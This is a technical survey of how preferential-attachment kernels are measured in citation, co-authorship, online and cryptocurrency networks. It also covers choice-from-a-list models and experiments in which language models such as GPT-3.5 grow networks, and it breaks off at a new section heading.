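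Newman's *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks* corrects for the network's growth by weighting each new link by N/n(k), where N is the number of nodes when the link is added and n(k) is the number with the same degree, k, as the node that receives it. Links to nodes of a rare degree therefore count for more. If links landed at random, the weighted count would be the same at every degree.

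### Co-authors, film actors and the Internet

Jeong and colleagues found roughly linear kernels for citations (γ = 0.95) and the Internet (1.05), but sublinear ones for film actors (0.81) and co-authorship among neuroscientists (0.79). Newman also studied co-authorship. He built a network from five years of papers, recorded where new links appeared in the sixth, and got 1.04 for biomedicine and 0.89 for physics.

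In Newman's co-authorship data, the rate rose almost linearly at first and then fell beyond about 150 collaborators in physics and 600 in biomedicine. Newman attributed the fall to the limits on how many people anyone can work with, which are also a reason to expect γ below 1. But part of the fall could come from the method. In *Choosing to grow a graph*, Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018) applied the same method to a simulated network of 2,000 nodes with an exactly linear kernel, and the estimated kernel still dropped at the highest degrees. The method assumes that the mix of available degrees stays the same, but in a young network no node has many links yet. *Correlations in Bipartite Collaboration Networks* reports a similar false cutoff in simulated data. The error is probably smaller in Newman's data, because a five-year network already contains many well-connected scientists.

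The results for similar networks also disagree by more than their stated margins of error. *Correlations in Bipartite Collaboration Networks* gives about 0.65 for actors, while Jeong and colleagues found 0.81 ± 0.1. It gives 0.6 for astrophysicists and about 0.75 for other scientists, and calls this a striking contrast to Newman's nearly linear result.

Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the order of events. Perc describes a study of genetic programming researchers that gave γ = 0.76. Reversing the order of papers within each period gave 0.88, and a random order gave 0.85. An exponent of 0.8 for co-authorship could therefore easily be 0.7 or 0.9. Perc also reports lower values, between 0.5 and 0.7, from a Norwegian survey of how people with more past sexual partners find new ones.

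A sublinear kernel should give a stretched exponential tail, but Jeong and colleagues found that a power law fitted the actor and co-author networks better. They attribute this to links between existing members, which make up most of the new links in these networks. When they measured the two kinds of link separately for the actors, the kernel was close to linear for links between existing members and clearly sublinear only for links made by newcomers. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* reports the same linear pattern for links between established mathematicians and between established neuroscientists. A single exponent for the whole network can therefore be an average of two different kernels, and the more common kind of link has more effect on the tail.

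### Citations

*Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005) covers every citation between papers in the Physical Review journals from 1893 to 2003, a total of 353,268 papers and 3,110,839 citations. In 2000, papers attracted citations at a rate nearly proportional to the number they already had, especially below 150 citations, where almost all the papers are.

In theory, a linear kernel produces a power law. Yet the distribution of citations curved downwards on logarithmic axes, and much of it closely fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve. Redner noted that a kernel slightly below linear, k/(1 + a ln k), would produce a log-normal distribution. But the measured kernel seemed, if anything, slightly above linear, so this didn't resolve the paradox.

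Redner's data mix papers of very different ages, and old papers attract fewer new citations than young ones with the same citation count. In *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process* (2012), Golosovsky and Solomon avoided this problem by following 40,195 physics papers, all published in 1984. They found that γ was 1 soon after publication and gradually rose to about 1.25. Mathematics and economics papers from the same year gave almost the same exponents. *The transition towards immortality* (2013) puts the exponent for citations at 1.2 to 1.3, and Golosovsky's survey gives about 1.25 for patents as well.

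With γ = 1.25, a paper with 100 citations attracts about 18 times as many new ones as a paper of the same age with 10. Condensation, in which one paper ends up with nearly all citations, requires the leader to keep benefiting from its lead, and ageing prevents this for most papers. The citation rate falls roughly as the square of a paper's age, so a ten-year-old paper attracts only about a quarter as many new citations as a five-year-old paper with the same count. For nine papers in ten, citations have nearly stopped after 10 to 15 years.

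The exceptions are papers with more than about 50 to 70 citations. Golosovsky and Solomon compared papers with the same total number of citations and checked whether those that gained more last year also gained more this year. The correlation was about 0.14 for papers with 6 citations, 0.53 for those with 60 and 0.91 for those with 600. Recent popularity therefore matters separately from the total, and the formula k^γ leaves it out. A simulation that included last year's citations closely reproduced the real distribution, while one without them gave too few citations.

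This could also resolve Redner's paradox. In Golosovsky and Solomon's data, the tail of the citation distribution curves downwards a few years after publication, then looks straight for a long time, and later starts to curve upwards. They conclude that the power law in citations is a temporary stage, produced by ageing, luck and a superlinear kernel together.

### Quality can look like preference

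All these methods compare nodes that have many links with nodes that have few. But nodes may have gained many links because they are better, and may keep gaining them for that reason even if the number they already have makes no difference.

Suppose that each paper attracts citations at its own fixed rate, regardless of how many it already has. Let the expected number of citations in ten years follow an exponential distribution across papers, with a mean of 9. Papers with K citations in their first ten years can then expect 0.9 × (K + 1) in the next ten, which is 0.9 for those with none, 9 for those with 9, and 90 for those with 99. This is the linear kernel that Price proposed, including the head start of one citation, even though this model has no preferential attachment.

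Golosovsky shows that something similar happens whenever quality varies widely enough, and confirms it with a simulation of 400,000 nodes. This may explain why measured head starts for citations are usually close to 1. It can't easily explain γ = 1.25, because differences in quality produce a linear kernel, not a superlinear one.

An observer who compares nodes at two dates would measure γ = 1 under either fixed quality or real preferential attachment, but the two lead to different outcomes later. If quality is fixed and existing links have no effect, giving a node extra links doesn't help it attract more, and a better newcomer overtakes a leader that was merely lucky early on. With real preferential attachment, extra links would attract more links, so a lucky early lead could last even against a better newcomer.

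### Likelihood methods

Researchers can at least partly separate quality from preference by following the same nodes for longer. If a scientist finds new collaborators no faster with 20 than with 10, the number of collaborators probably doesn't affect the rate. Likelihood methods use this information because they consider every link alongside the alternatives available when it formed.

For any value of γ, the kernel formula gives the probability that a link went to the node it did. The method multiplies these probabilities over all links and picks the γ with the largest product. For example, in one copy of the three-node network, with 8, 2 and 1 links, the newcomer links to the node with 8 links, and in a second copy it links to the node with 2. The probability of both choices together is 14.6% at γ = 0.5, 13.2% at γ = 1 and 5.4% at γ = 2. It is highest at about γ = 0.6, which is the estimate.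 An estimate from only two links is almost useless, but one from thousands can be precise.

Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017), in *PAFit*, present free software for this. It doesn't assume that the kernel is a power of k, and instead estimates a separate value A(k) for every degree. It also gives each node a fitness, a fixed number that multiplies its chance of getting a link:

P(node i receives the next link) is proportional to A(k_i) × fitness of i

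With so many unknowns, the estimates could fit the noise, so the software penalises kernels that bend sharply on logarithmic axes and fitness values that spread too widely. It sets the strength of the penalties by estimating the kernel from about the first three quarters of the new links and checking how well that kernel predicts the rest.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 nodes with γ = 0.5 and unequal fitness. The software estimated γ as 0.52 when it also estimated fitness, and as 0.60 when it ignored fitness. The second overestimate is expected, because the software then attributes some of the effect of fitness to the kernel. The error would probably be larger if fitness varied more.

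They then applied it to 1,498 scientists who study networks, linked if they had written a paper together, and got γ = 1.00 ± 0.05. On the same data, the older methods of Jeong and Newman gave estimates too uncertain to show whether the kernel was sublinear, linear or superlinear. The best connected scientist had only 37 collaborators, so the result is weak evidence about how a kernel behaves for large hubs. Although the measured kernel was linear, the degree distribution didn't match what linear attachment alone would produce.

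### Followers on Flickr

People also form links because they have acquaintances in common. In Newman's physics data, two scientists who had five collaborators in common were about 200 times as likely to start working together as two who had none. People with many links have more acquaintances in common with everyone else, so a preference for friends of friends can be mistaken for a preference for people with many links.

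Overgoor and colleagues treat each link as a choice, much as economists study whether commuters take the bus or the car. Each candidate's utility is the sum of measurable features and a random term. If the only feature is γ log k and the random term has a standard form, the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to exp(γ log k) = k^γ. Preferential attachment is therefore a special case of a model economists already used, and it is easy to add closeness, age or other measurable features to the sum.

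They tested this on Flickr, a photo-sharing site where users follow each other. For each of 20,000 new links, they compared the user who gained a follower with 24 randomly chosen users who did not. When they accounted only for follower counts and whether the other user already followed back, γ was 1.15. Adding whether the two users were already friends of friends lowered γ to 0.72, and adding the exact number of steps between them lowered it to 0.54.

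The lower exponent, 0.54, is better for asking whether people are attracted to popularity itself, but it doesn't show that Flickr's leaders will stay small. The higher exponent is more relevant for predicting whether they pull away, because it includes the followers they gain through closeness, which is partly a result of popularity. Somebody with 1,000 followers is only two steps away from everyone who follows any of them, so having followers brings in more followers even if nobody looks at the count. Redirection produces a linear kernel in the same way. The higher exponent may also include the effects of quality, which this analysis doesn't remove.

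Ignoring age can also distort the exponent, in either direction. In a citation network, Overgoor and colleagues found that older papers attracted fewer new citations than younger ones with the same citation count. Accounting for age increased the estimated effect of citation count and gave a roughly linear kernel. In a network where old members attract links for reasons other than their degree, ignoring age would exaggerate preference.

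Some kernels are hard to tell apart even with a good likelihood method. Overgoor and colleagues simulated a network of 10,000 nodes in which half the links attached at random and half followed a linear kernel. A sublinear kernel with γ = 0.5 and no random links fitted the result almost as well. In the long run, though, the mixture produces a power-law tail with ν = 5, while γ = 0.5 produces a stretched exponential. The mixture behaves like a kernel k + w, in which the constant w matters most for nodes with few links and makes the linear growth hard to detect until k is large.

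### Online networks

*Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (Kunegis, Blattner and Moser, 2013) is the largest comparison of kernels, covering 47 online networks that range from email and film ratings to Wikipedia edits. For each network, the researchers started with the first three quarters of the links and measured which nodes received the last quarter. They found that γ was below 1 in 70% of the networks and above 1 in 30%.

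Kunegis and colleagues found that the kernel varied with the type of network. Ratings, messages, tags and social links gave sublinear kernels, while networks of repeated interactions, such as people listening to songs, gave superlinear ones. Edits gave superlinear kernels on all the Wikipedias they studied, but sublinear ones on most smaller wikis, such as Wikibooks and Wikiquote. They suggest that social norms among Wikipedia's editors might be one reason, but they did not test this.

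These exponents depend heavily on how the method treats nodes that gain no links. Kunegis and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each node's new links, first adding 0.1 to every count because zero has no logarithm. If the kernel is exactly linear and nodes gain on average one new link for every three they have, comparing nodes with 1 link and 100 links this way gives a slope of 1.3. If they gain one for every thirty, the slope is 0.83. A linear kernel can therefore look superlinear in a network where old nodes are still gaining links quickly and sublinear in one where most links go to new nodes. This could explain some of the differences between types of network.

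Kunegis and colleagues classified Flickr as sublinear, but Overgoor and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.15 from what appears to be the same set of 33 million links, before they took closeness into account. A difference in method was therefore enough to change the estimate for the same network from below 1 to above 1.

The table lists the main exponents. The margins of error are those the researchers reported, and they don't account for differences between methods.

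| Network | Size | γ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in biomedicine | 1,648,660 scientists | 1.04 ± 0.04 | Newman |
| Co-authors in physics | 58,342 scientists | 0.89 | Newman |
| Co-authors in neuroscience | 209,293 scientists | 0.79 ± 0.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Film actors | 392,340 actors | 0.81 ± 0.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Internet | 12,409 networks | 1.05 | Jeong and colleagues |
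| Citations of 1988 papers in one physics journal | 1,736 papers | 0.95 ± 0.1 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Citations within the Physical Review journals | 353,268 papers | Close to 1 | Redner |
| Citations of 1984 physics papers | 40,195 papers | 1, rising to 1.25 | Golosovsky and Solomon |
| Co-authors in network science | 1,498 scientists | 1.00 ± 0.05 | Pham and colleagues |
| Followers on Flickr | 20,000 new links | 1.15, or 0.54 with closeness | Overgoor and colleagues |
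| 47 online networks | 28,244 to 267 million links | Below 1 in 70%, above 1 in 30% | Kunegis and colleagues |

Most of these values lie between 0.8 and 1.25, and none is close to 2. Because of the problems with the methods, it is hard to say for certain whether γ is above or below 1 in any one network. A flat kernel (γ = 0) fits badly in almost every case.

### Power laws without linear kernels

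Physicists originally took power-law tails as evidence for linear attachment, and networks with such tails became known as scale-free. The direct measurements weaken this argument. Redner's citation data and Pham and colleagues' data on network scientists have kernels close to linear, but their distributions don't follow the power law that a linear kernel should produce. In the actor and neuroscience networks, a power law fits even though the overall kernel is sublinear.

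Kunegis and colleagues found no clear relation between γ and the tail exponent ν in their 47 networks. They did find a moderate tendency for the largest node to be bigger in networks with larger γ, but only for kernels far from linear, not for those near γ = 1, the range of most interest.

To test how misleading the tail of a degree distribution can be, Overgoor and colleagues simulated networks in which newcomers had no preference for degree and linked either to a random node or to a friend of a friend. When friends of friends received most of the links, the tail looked like that of a network with strong preferential attachment. They advise against estimating a growth rule from a degree distribution. Even with the full record of links, a model that allowed only for random links and linear attachment wrongly attributed 45% of the links to preference for degree in a network where half went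 to friends of friends.

A power law is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a nearly linear kernel in a real network. Whether a given distribution is a power law is still a reasonable statistical question, but answering it would not determine γ.

### Payments in Bitcoin and Ethereum

Banks keep payments private, so measuring a kernel for money is usually difficult. Bitcoin is an exception because all its transactions are public. Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues (2013), in *Do the rich get richer?*, used the transactions up to May 2013, which involved 13,086,528 addresses. Addresses work roughly like account numbers. They drew a link from one address to another if there was at least one payment between them.

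To estimate γ, they arranged the addresses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of degree k, and gave each one a length proportional to k^γ. With γ = 1, three addresses with 1, 2 and 8 links would take up 9%, 18% and 73% of the line. New links land evenly along the line if the chosen γ is right, but too many land at the low-degree end if it is too high. Because the line's length is fixed, they could analyse links from different years together even though the network had grown enormously.

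For new links, γ was about 1. For money, the balance of an address replaced the degree, and each unit of currency received counted as a separate event. The best exponent was about 0.8, though no single power fitted well. Among addresses whose balance rose over a month, the size of the increase gave an exponent of 0.857. The distribution of balances was also consistent with an exponent below 1. A stretched exponential fitted it better than a power law, with the shape that the theory of growing networks predicts for γ = 0.873.

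In *The rich still get richer*, Kondor, Bulatovic and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with data up to February 2020, when Bitcoin had 610 million addresses. They added Ethereum, the second most important cryptocurrency, which had 68 million. Ethereum has smart contracts, which are programs that can receive payments. The exponents are approximate because the researchers compared only a few candidate values.

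| What an address receives | γ |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin: payment from a new partner | 1 |
| Bitcoin: repeat payment from an old partner | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Bitcoin: amount of money, depending on balance | 0.85 |
| Ethereum: payment to an ordinary address | 1.15 (not a very good fit) |
| Ethereum: payment to a smart contract | 0.85 (1 if the payer is new) |

The Bitcoin exponents hardly changed while the network grew enormously and the currency went from a niche to a large market. This is better evidence than a single measurement, although repeating a flawed method would also give the same answer twice. Repeat payments are superlinear, like the repeated interactions in Kunegis and colleagues' data. One possible reason is that an address with many regular partners often belongs to a business, and businesses receive repeat payments from each partner more often.

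With γ = 0.85, an address with 1,000 times the balance of another receives about 355 times as much money, or about a third as much per coin it already holds. On its own, this would slowly reduce inequality between existing addresses, but Bitcoin balances were extremely unequal throughout. In 2013, about 6% of the addresses held 94% of the money.

This does not measure the return on wealth, because the method counts only money coming in, and many addresses lose their whole balance within a month. Users often move their coins to new addresses for privacy, which appears as one address going bankrupt and another getting rich. One person can also have any number of addresses. A kernel for addresses could therefore be sublinear even if the richest owners were earning the highest percentage returns.

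### Converting returns into an exponent

For ordinary investments, researchers can estimate γ without a network. The return per unit held is proportional to k^(γ−1), so two percentage returns at different sizes are enough:

γ = 1 + ln(ratio of returns)/ln(ratio of holdings)

If one fortune earns 4% and another 1,000 times larger earns 6%, the exponent γ is 1 + ln 1.5/ln 1,000, or about 1.06. An error of 0.1 in γ would be respectable in a study of citations, but it is far too large here because it exceeds the 0.06 that separates this case from linear attachment.

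In some systems the designers choose the exponent. Proof of stake, a common way to run a cryptocurrency, sets γ to 1 by making each participant's chance of earning the next reward proportional to their stake, which is the coins they have locked up. If everyone adds their rewards to their stake, the system is a Pólya urn that starts with a great many balls, so luck barely changes anyone's share. If the total stake at the start equals a million rewards, a participant who starts with 10% of it will on average keep 10%, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points, however long the system runs. Participants who spend their rewards lose share to those who add them to their stake.

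Costs can change this. Suppose that every stake earns 4% a year and that running the computer it requires costs 20 coins a year, whatever the size of the stake. After costs, a participant with 1,000 coins earns 2%, one with 100,000 coins earns 3.98%, and one with 10 million earns almost exactly 4%. The formula gives γ = 1.15 between the small stake and the middle one, and 1.001 between the middle one and the large one. Small participants fall behind, but large ones keep pace with each other, so the advantage of size disappears before anyone can use it to take over the system. An exponent measured among small holders can therefore be a poor guide to growth among the largest.

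## 2014–2015: choosing the best connected from a short list

With a kernel k^γ, every node has some chance of getting the next link. An agent that reads a list of candidates and always picks the most popular one gives the others no chance. If the list has three nodes with 8, 2 and 1 links, the first is certain to get the link, and it still would be if the other two had 7 links each. No finite γ reproduces this, because the other nodes' chances grow as their degrees approach the first's.

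Few agents can read a list of a million nodes, so a search engine or platform usually picks some candidates first. A chooser's exposure is the number of candidates it sees. By 2014, physicists and mathematicians had worked out what happens when newcomers choose the best connected node from a short list, and the result depends mostly on how nodes get onto the list.

### Lists that favour well-connected nodes

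Suppose a search engine fills each list with d independent draws, each picking a node with probability proportional to its degree. The newcomer links to the best connected node on the list. With d = 1, the list has only one node, so the rule is ordinary linear attachment.

Krapivsky and Redner (2013), in *Choice-Driven Phase Transition in Complex Networks*, found the leader's size with a short argument. Let the network have N nodes and the leader xN links. All the degrees add up to about 2N, so one draw picks the leader with probability x/2. All d draws miss it with probability (1 − x/2)^d, and otherwise it gets the link. For x to stay constant, the leader must gain x links per newcomer on average:

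1 − (1 − x/2)^d = x

For d = 2, the left side is x − x²/4, which is less than x for any positive x, so the only solution is x = 0. For d = 3, multiplying out and dividing by x gives x² − 6x + 4 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is x = 3 − √5. With d = 3, therefore, about 76% of nodes link to the leader, however large the network grows.

x = 0 also solves the equation for d = 3, but it is unstable. While x is small, d draws include the leader with a probability of about dx/2, and its degree grows as N^(d/2). For d = 1 this is the familiar square root. For d = 3 it is N^1.5, which is faster than the network itself grows, so the leader's share rises until it reaches 76%.

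Second place gains a link only when every draw misses the leader, which slows it down considerably:

| Entries on the list | Nodes that link to the leader | Growth of the second-largest degree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | N^0.57 |
| 4 | 91% | N^0.32 |
| 5 | 96% | N^0.18 |
| 10 | 99.9% | N^0.01 |

This is condensation, but it differs from the kind a superlinear kernel produces. With γ above 1, the leader's share tends to 100%, whereas here it stops at 76% because 24% of the lists don't include the leader. The other nodes also keep a power-law distribution, with ν ≈ 2.7 for d = 3.

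Krapivsky and Redner checked the argument by simulation, using two draws from the slightly steeper display rule k − 1/2. The same reasoning predicts that 75% of the nodes link to the leader. In 50 networks of 100 million nodes, the average was 75.03%.

Malyshkin and Paquette (2014) supplied proofs in *The power of choice combined with preferential attachment*. They first showed that one node eventually takes the lead for good, so they could follow that node instead of a changing leader. They then proved that, for d above 2, that node's degree divided by N tends to the positive solution of the equation with probability one.

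Haslegrave and Jordan (2014), in *Preferential attachment with choice*, got the same numbers without tracking the leader. They calculated p, the fraction of all link ends that belong to nodes of limited degree, and found that it is the smallest positive root of p^d − 2p + 1 = 0. Substituting p = 1 − x/2 gives the equation above. For d = 3, p is about 0.618, which leaves 38% of the link ends, or 0.76 per node, for the leader.

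### Lists of two

For d = 2, the leader's share does fall to zero, but so slowly that it hardly matters. According to the formula, x falls by about x²/4 whenever ln N rises by one, so

x = 4/(ln N + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the early history. Malyshkin and Paquette proved that x ln N tends to 4. (Krapivsky and Redner had estimated a smaller leader, of order N/(ln N)².)

In practice, a choice between two nodes is enough to produce a dominant leader. In one of Krapivsky and Redner's simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, the leader had 3,399 links, compared with about 140 under linear attachment without choice. This corresponds to C ≈ 2.6, at which the leader would still be linked to 24% of the nodes in a network of a million and 17% in a network of a billion. Its share would fall to 1% only at around 10^173 nodes.

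### Less consistent choosers

Malyshkin (2016), in *Preferential attachment combined with the random number of choices*, let the list length vary at random from one newcomer to the next, and proved that the leader keeps a fixed share if the average length is above 2. Suppose nine newcomers in ten follow plain linear attachment, which amounts to a list of one, and the tenth picks the best connected of 20 nodes. The average length is 2.9, and the leader ends up with links to about 14% of all nodes. A minority of agents that always pick the top entry can therefore create a permanent hub in a population that would not otherwise have one.

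Drawing nodes in proportion to k + w instead of k favors small nodes and raises the threshold, so the average list length must exceed 2 + w.

Links can also concentrate when newcomers choose the second-best connected node on their list. Haslegrave and Jordan proved that, with lists of seven or more, a fixed share of the links goes to a fraction of the nodes that shrinks toward zero as the network grows. For lists of seven, that share is about 45% of all link ends. Krapivsky and Redner had expected this concentration only when newcomers chose the best connected node, because when newcomers took the less connected of two, the largest degree in a network of 10,000 nodes was only 8.

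When the list has six entries, second-best choosers prevent condensation, but only in the limit. The rapid fall in the degree distribution begins somewhere between 10^10 and 10^25 links, so no real network would show it.

These models allow the same node to appear twice on a list, which a real platform would avoid. Repeats make almost no difference for choosers who take the top entry, since drawing the leader a second time doesn't change their choice. Repeats could matter more for second-best choosers, but Haslegrave and Jordan showed that their counterexamples also hold without them.

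### Lists drawn at random

If the list contains s different nodes and every node is equally likely to be on it, the leader appears on it with probability s/N. Its chance of getting a link can't be higher than that, whatever the chooser prefers.

While the network has no more than s nodes, the list includes everyone and the leader can gain every link. After that, its expected gains are at most s/N per newcomer, and these add up to about s ln(N/s). The ceiling on its average degree is therefore

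s + s ln(N/s)

With lists of 50 and a network of 1,500 nodes, the leader's ceiling is 50 + 170 = 220 links, give or take about 11 by chance. In a network of a million nodes, the ceiling is 545 links, so the leader's share falls from 15% to 0.05%.

In a small network, this rule can appear to concentrate links more than linear attachment does. Under linear attachment, the best connected of 1,500 nodes has about 55 links, a quarter of the ceiling for lists of 50. The linear leader exceeds that ceiling only beyond about 90,000 nodes. An experiment with a thousand or so agents could therefore produce a large hub even though the rule cannot sustain one as the network grows.

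D'Souza, Krapivsky and Moore (2007), in *The power of choice in network growth*, solved this model by counting nodes of each degree. For large k, the fraction with more than k links falls exponentially, as [s/(s + 1)]^k. For s = 50, each tenfold increase in the size of the network adds 116 links to the largest degree, while the ceiling formula gives 115. The formula is less accurate for very short lists. At s = 1 it gives 2.3 extra links, but the correct figure is 3.3, because many nodes have close to the largest degree and chance puts one of them ahead.

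Analysts can also misjudge the choosers' preferences when they infer them from the degree distribution. *Winner takes it all*, by Štefančić and Zlatić, simulated networks of a million nodes with lists of 10, 100 and 1,000. The degrees roughly followed a power law up to about the length of the list, then fell exponentially. A stretched exponential fitted almost as well overall, though worse in the tail. An analyst might therefore conclude that the newcomers had a weak, sublinear preference for popular nodes, when they had the strongest preference possible.

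### Display and selection together

A node gets a link only if it is on the list and the chooser picks it, so its chance is a product:

P(node gets the link) = P(node is on the list) × P(chooser picks it from the list)

The next table gives the approximate largest degree in a network of a million nodes when each list has three entries. It combines the results above for picking the best connected entry and for picking one at random.

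| How nodes get onto the list | Newcomer picks at random | Newcomer picks the best connected |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 20 | 43 |
| In proportion to degree | 1,400 | 764,000 |

Picking the best connected entry about doubles the largest degree if the lists are random, but multiplies it by more than 500 if the lists favour well-connected nodes. Agents with the same preference can therefore produce either a fairly level network or one with a dominant hub, depending on a display rule they do not control.

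The product is generally not a power of k. When choosers pick the best connected entry from random lists of 50, about 94% of the nodes in a large network have a single link. A node with two links therefore outranks nearly all the others, and is 68 times as likely to get the next link as a node with one. But a node with 100 links is already chosen about 92% of the times it appears on a list, so doubling its links to 200 raises its chance of getting the next link by only 8%. The first doubling corresponds to γ ≈ 6 and the second to γ ≈ 0.1. A single exponent fitted to such data would depend mostly on which degrees were common in the sample.

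A short random list also limits choosers with a milder preference. Suppose they pick from the 50 entries in proportion to degree. The other 49 have about 98 links in total, so a node with 8 links is chosen about 7.5% of the time when it appears on the list, and a node with 1,000 links about 91%. The larger node has 125 times as many links but only about 12 times the chance. Mossa, Barthélémy and colleagues simulated this rule in *Truncation of power law behavior in "scale-free" network models* and found that the power law of linear attachment gives way to an exponential decline at high degrees. If the list's length is fixed, the degree at which the decline begins stops increasing once the network is large enough.

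They saw a similar fall beyond roughly 200,000 incoming links in data on about 200 million web pages. They suggested that web authors know only some of the pages they could link to. That is possible, but the data did not include which pages the web authors had seen.

The ceiling on the leader's share depends on the list staying short as the network grows. If a platform always shows a random tenth of its catalogue, the leader appears on a tenth of all lists. If newcomers always choose the best-connected entry they see, the leader gets a tenth of their links, however large the network becomes. Second place gets 9%, from the lists that include it but not the leader.

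Lists that lengthen as the network grows can produce condensation even when the display is sublinear. In Malyshkin (2019), *Sublinear preferential attachment combined with the growing number of choices*, each draw picks a node in proportion to k^γ, with γ below 1, and the list length grows as N^g. A leader with a fixed share of the links has a weight of order N^γ, compared with a total of order N, so its average number of appearances on each list is proportional to N^(γ+g−1). Malyshkin proved that the leader's share of newcomers' links tends to zero if γ + g is below 1, a fixed value if it equals 1, and 100% if it is above 1. With γ = 0.5, the border is a list that grows as the square root of the number of nodes, for example from 100 entries at 10,000 nodes to 1,000 entries at a million.

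Experiments with language models also differ in how many options they show each agent. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, gave each agent the full list of nodes, so the display imposed no ceiling. In the simulated freight market of Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, concentration rose steeply for two of three vendors' models once random lists held more than about ten carriers.

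## 2023–2026: networks grown by language models in experiments

A language model given a list of nodes and their link counts could follow any attachment kernel, or ignore the counts. Since 2023, researchers have tested how models use the counts by having them grow networks. For each new node, the researchers make a separate call to a model, which reads a description of the existing nodes and chooses which of them to link to.

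### A preference for certain names

De Marzo and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo. In their prompt, they described a virtual social network and told the model, as a newcomer, to connect to a fixed number of people from a list. The list contained every existing node, up to 2,500 of them, each with a random three-character name and its number of links. The researchers shuffled the list at every step so that no node could gain from its position.

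A handful of nodes received nearly all the links, much as a superlinear kernel would produce. But some nodes still collected far more links than others when the researchers hid the link counts. Without the counts, newcomers should have produced γ = 0 and an exponential tail. Early arrival also gave no advantage, and a late node could become a hub.

The nodes' names caused this. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns some letter combinations a higher probability than others whatever the prompt contains, perhaps because they are more common in its training data. If the model is ten times as likely to write "tom" as "xqz", the node called "tom" receives ten times as many links, even if the model has no information about how many links either node has. A name therefore works like the fitness in Pham and colleagues' formula, a fixed number that multiplies a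 node's chance of receiving a link.

To cancel this advantage, De Marzo and colleagues dealt out the names again at random before every step, while each node kept its links. A popular name then helped a different node each time. With both choices, to show or hide the counts and to fix or reshuffle the names, they had four kinds of network:

| | Fixed names | Reshuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Link counts shown | A few hubs with nearly all the links | Broad distribution, older nodes have more links |
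| Link counts hidden | Broad distribution, age makes no difference | Narrow distribution, like γ = 0 |

When names were fixed and counts were hidden, an analyst comparing degrees at two dates would have found that well-connected nodes gained links faster. The analyst might then have reported preferential attachment, even though the agents could not see any degrees. The network with a few dominant hubs is also poor evidence for γ above 1, because the counts and the names both gave some nodes an advantage, and a fixed advantage can cause condensation even with a linear kernel.

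### Linear attachment, approximately

De Marzo and colleagues describe one network as linear, the one with visible counts and reshuffled names. They plotted the running total of the attachment rates at 300, 1,000 and 2,500 nodes. A linear kernel makes this total grow as k², and the curve followed k² over a longer range as the network grew. They did not report a fitted γ, and on such a plot k² is hard to tell from k^1.8, which would mean γ = 0.8. They also noted that the result needed further analysis to confirm, since large networks were expensive to simulate.

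Their tail exponent, ν = 1.93 ± 0.12, fits linear attachment badly. The kernel A(k) = k gives ν = 3, and a fit that includes the smallest degrees still gives about 2.3 or more. A kernel that is linear only for large k can produce any exponent above 2, so the upper end of the margin, 2.05, is just possible. If each newcomer makes m links, an exponent of 2.05 requires a kernel of roughly k − 0.95m. A node that doubled its initial m links would become 21 times as likely to get the next one, whereas proportional attachment would make it only twice as likely. A slightly superlinear kernel in a network too small to condense, as Krapivsky and Krioukov described, seems at least as plausible.

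Reshuffling the names makes the kernel look flatter than the model's preference for high counts. Suppose a model choosing among the three nodes with 8, 2 and 1 links follows γ = 2, but is also 100 times as likely to write one of the names as either of the others when link counts are equal. If the names are assigned at random each time, the nodes get the next link with average probabilities of 51%, 29% and 20%, close to the 54%, 27% and 19% for γ = 0.5. The effect averages out in a long list with mild name preferences, but GPT-3.5's preferences were strong enough to create hubs on their own. Without them, the model might have favoured high counts more steeply than the measured kernel suggests.

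### Neighbour lists, link counts and temperature

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) grew networks of 200 nodes to compare GPT-3.5 with three newer models, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt gave the names of each node's neighbours but not a link count, so the model had to infer which nodes were well connected.

All four models chose well-connected nodes more often than a random chooser would. GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference. When Papachristou and Yuan replaced the neighbour lists with plain link counts, the networks became star-like for every model they tried, probably because the models then had little besides the link counts to base their choices on.

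They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Before choosing a token, the software divides the model's scores by the temperature T and then turns them into probabilities. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A model that picks nodes in proportion to k^γ at T = 1 would therefore pick them in proportion to

k^(γ/T)

at any other temperature. Halving the temperature would double the kernel exponent. A model with a linear kernel at T = 1 would have γ = 2 at T = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0.67 at T = 1.5, so whoever sets the temperature could move it from one side of the border to the other. (The formula is exact only if a single token decides the choice, and names often take several.)

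The networks grown by GPT-3.5 changed in the direction the formula predicts. At T = 1.5, their degree distribution was statistically indistinguishable from that of Barabási and Albert's linear model, while at T = 0.5 a small core of nodes received most of the links. If γ was 1 at T = 1.5, the formula implies it was 3 at T = 0.5. With only 200 nodes, however, a statistical test can easily miss the difference between a linear kernel and a nearly linear one.

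A larger tail exponent ν means that the tail falls faster, so very large nodes are rarer. Papachristou and Yuan misread this in places. The newer models had slightly larger values of ν than GPT-3.5, which they took as a sign of stronger preferential attachment and more hubs. When discussing temperature, they also described a rising exponent as a heavier tail. For a prompt set in a school, they correctly concluded that a larger exponent meant fewer central nodes.

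The newer models may still have produced networks with stronger hubs. In a perfect star of 200 nodes, 199 nodes have one link and the other has 199. A power law fitted to all these degrees has ν ≈ 5, because the fit depends almost entirely on the 199 small nodes. The same fit gives about 2.3 for a network grown with a linear kernel, so the exponent can rise as a network turns into a star, even though a power law does not describe a star. The models' recorded choices are better evidence, and they show that the newer models had a stronger preference for well-connected nodes.

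### Over a million choices from short lists

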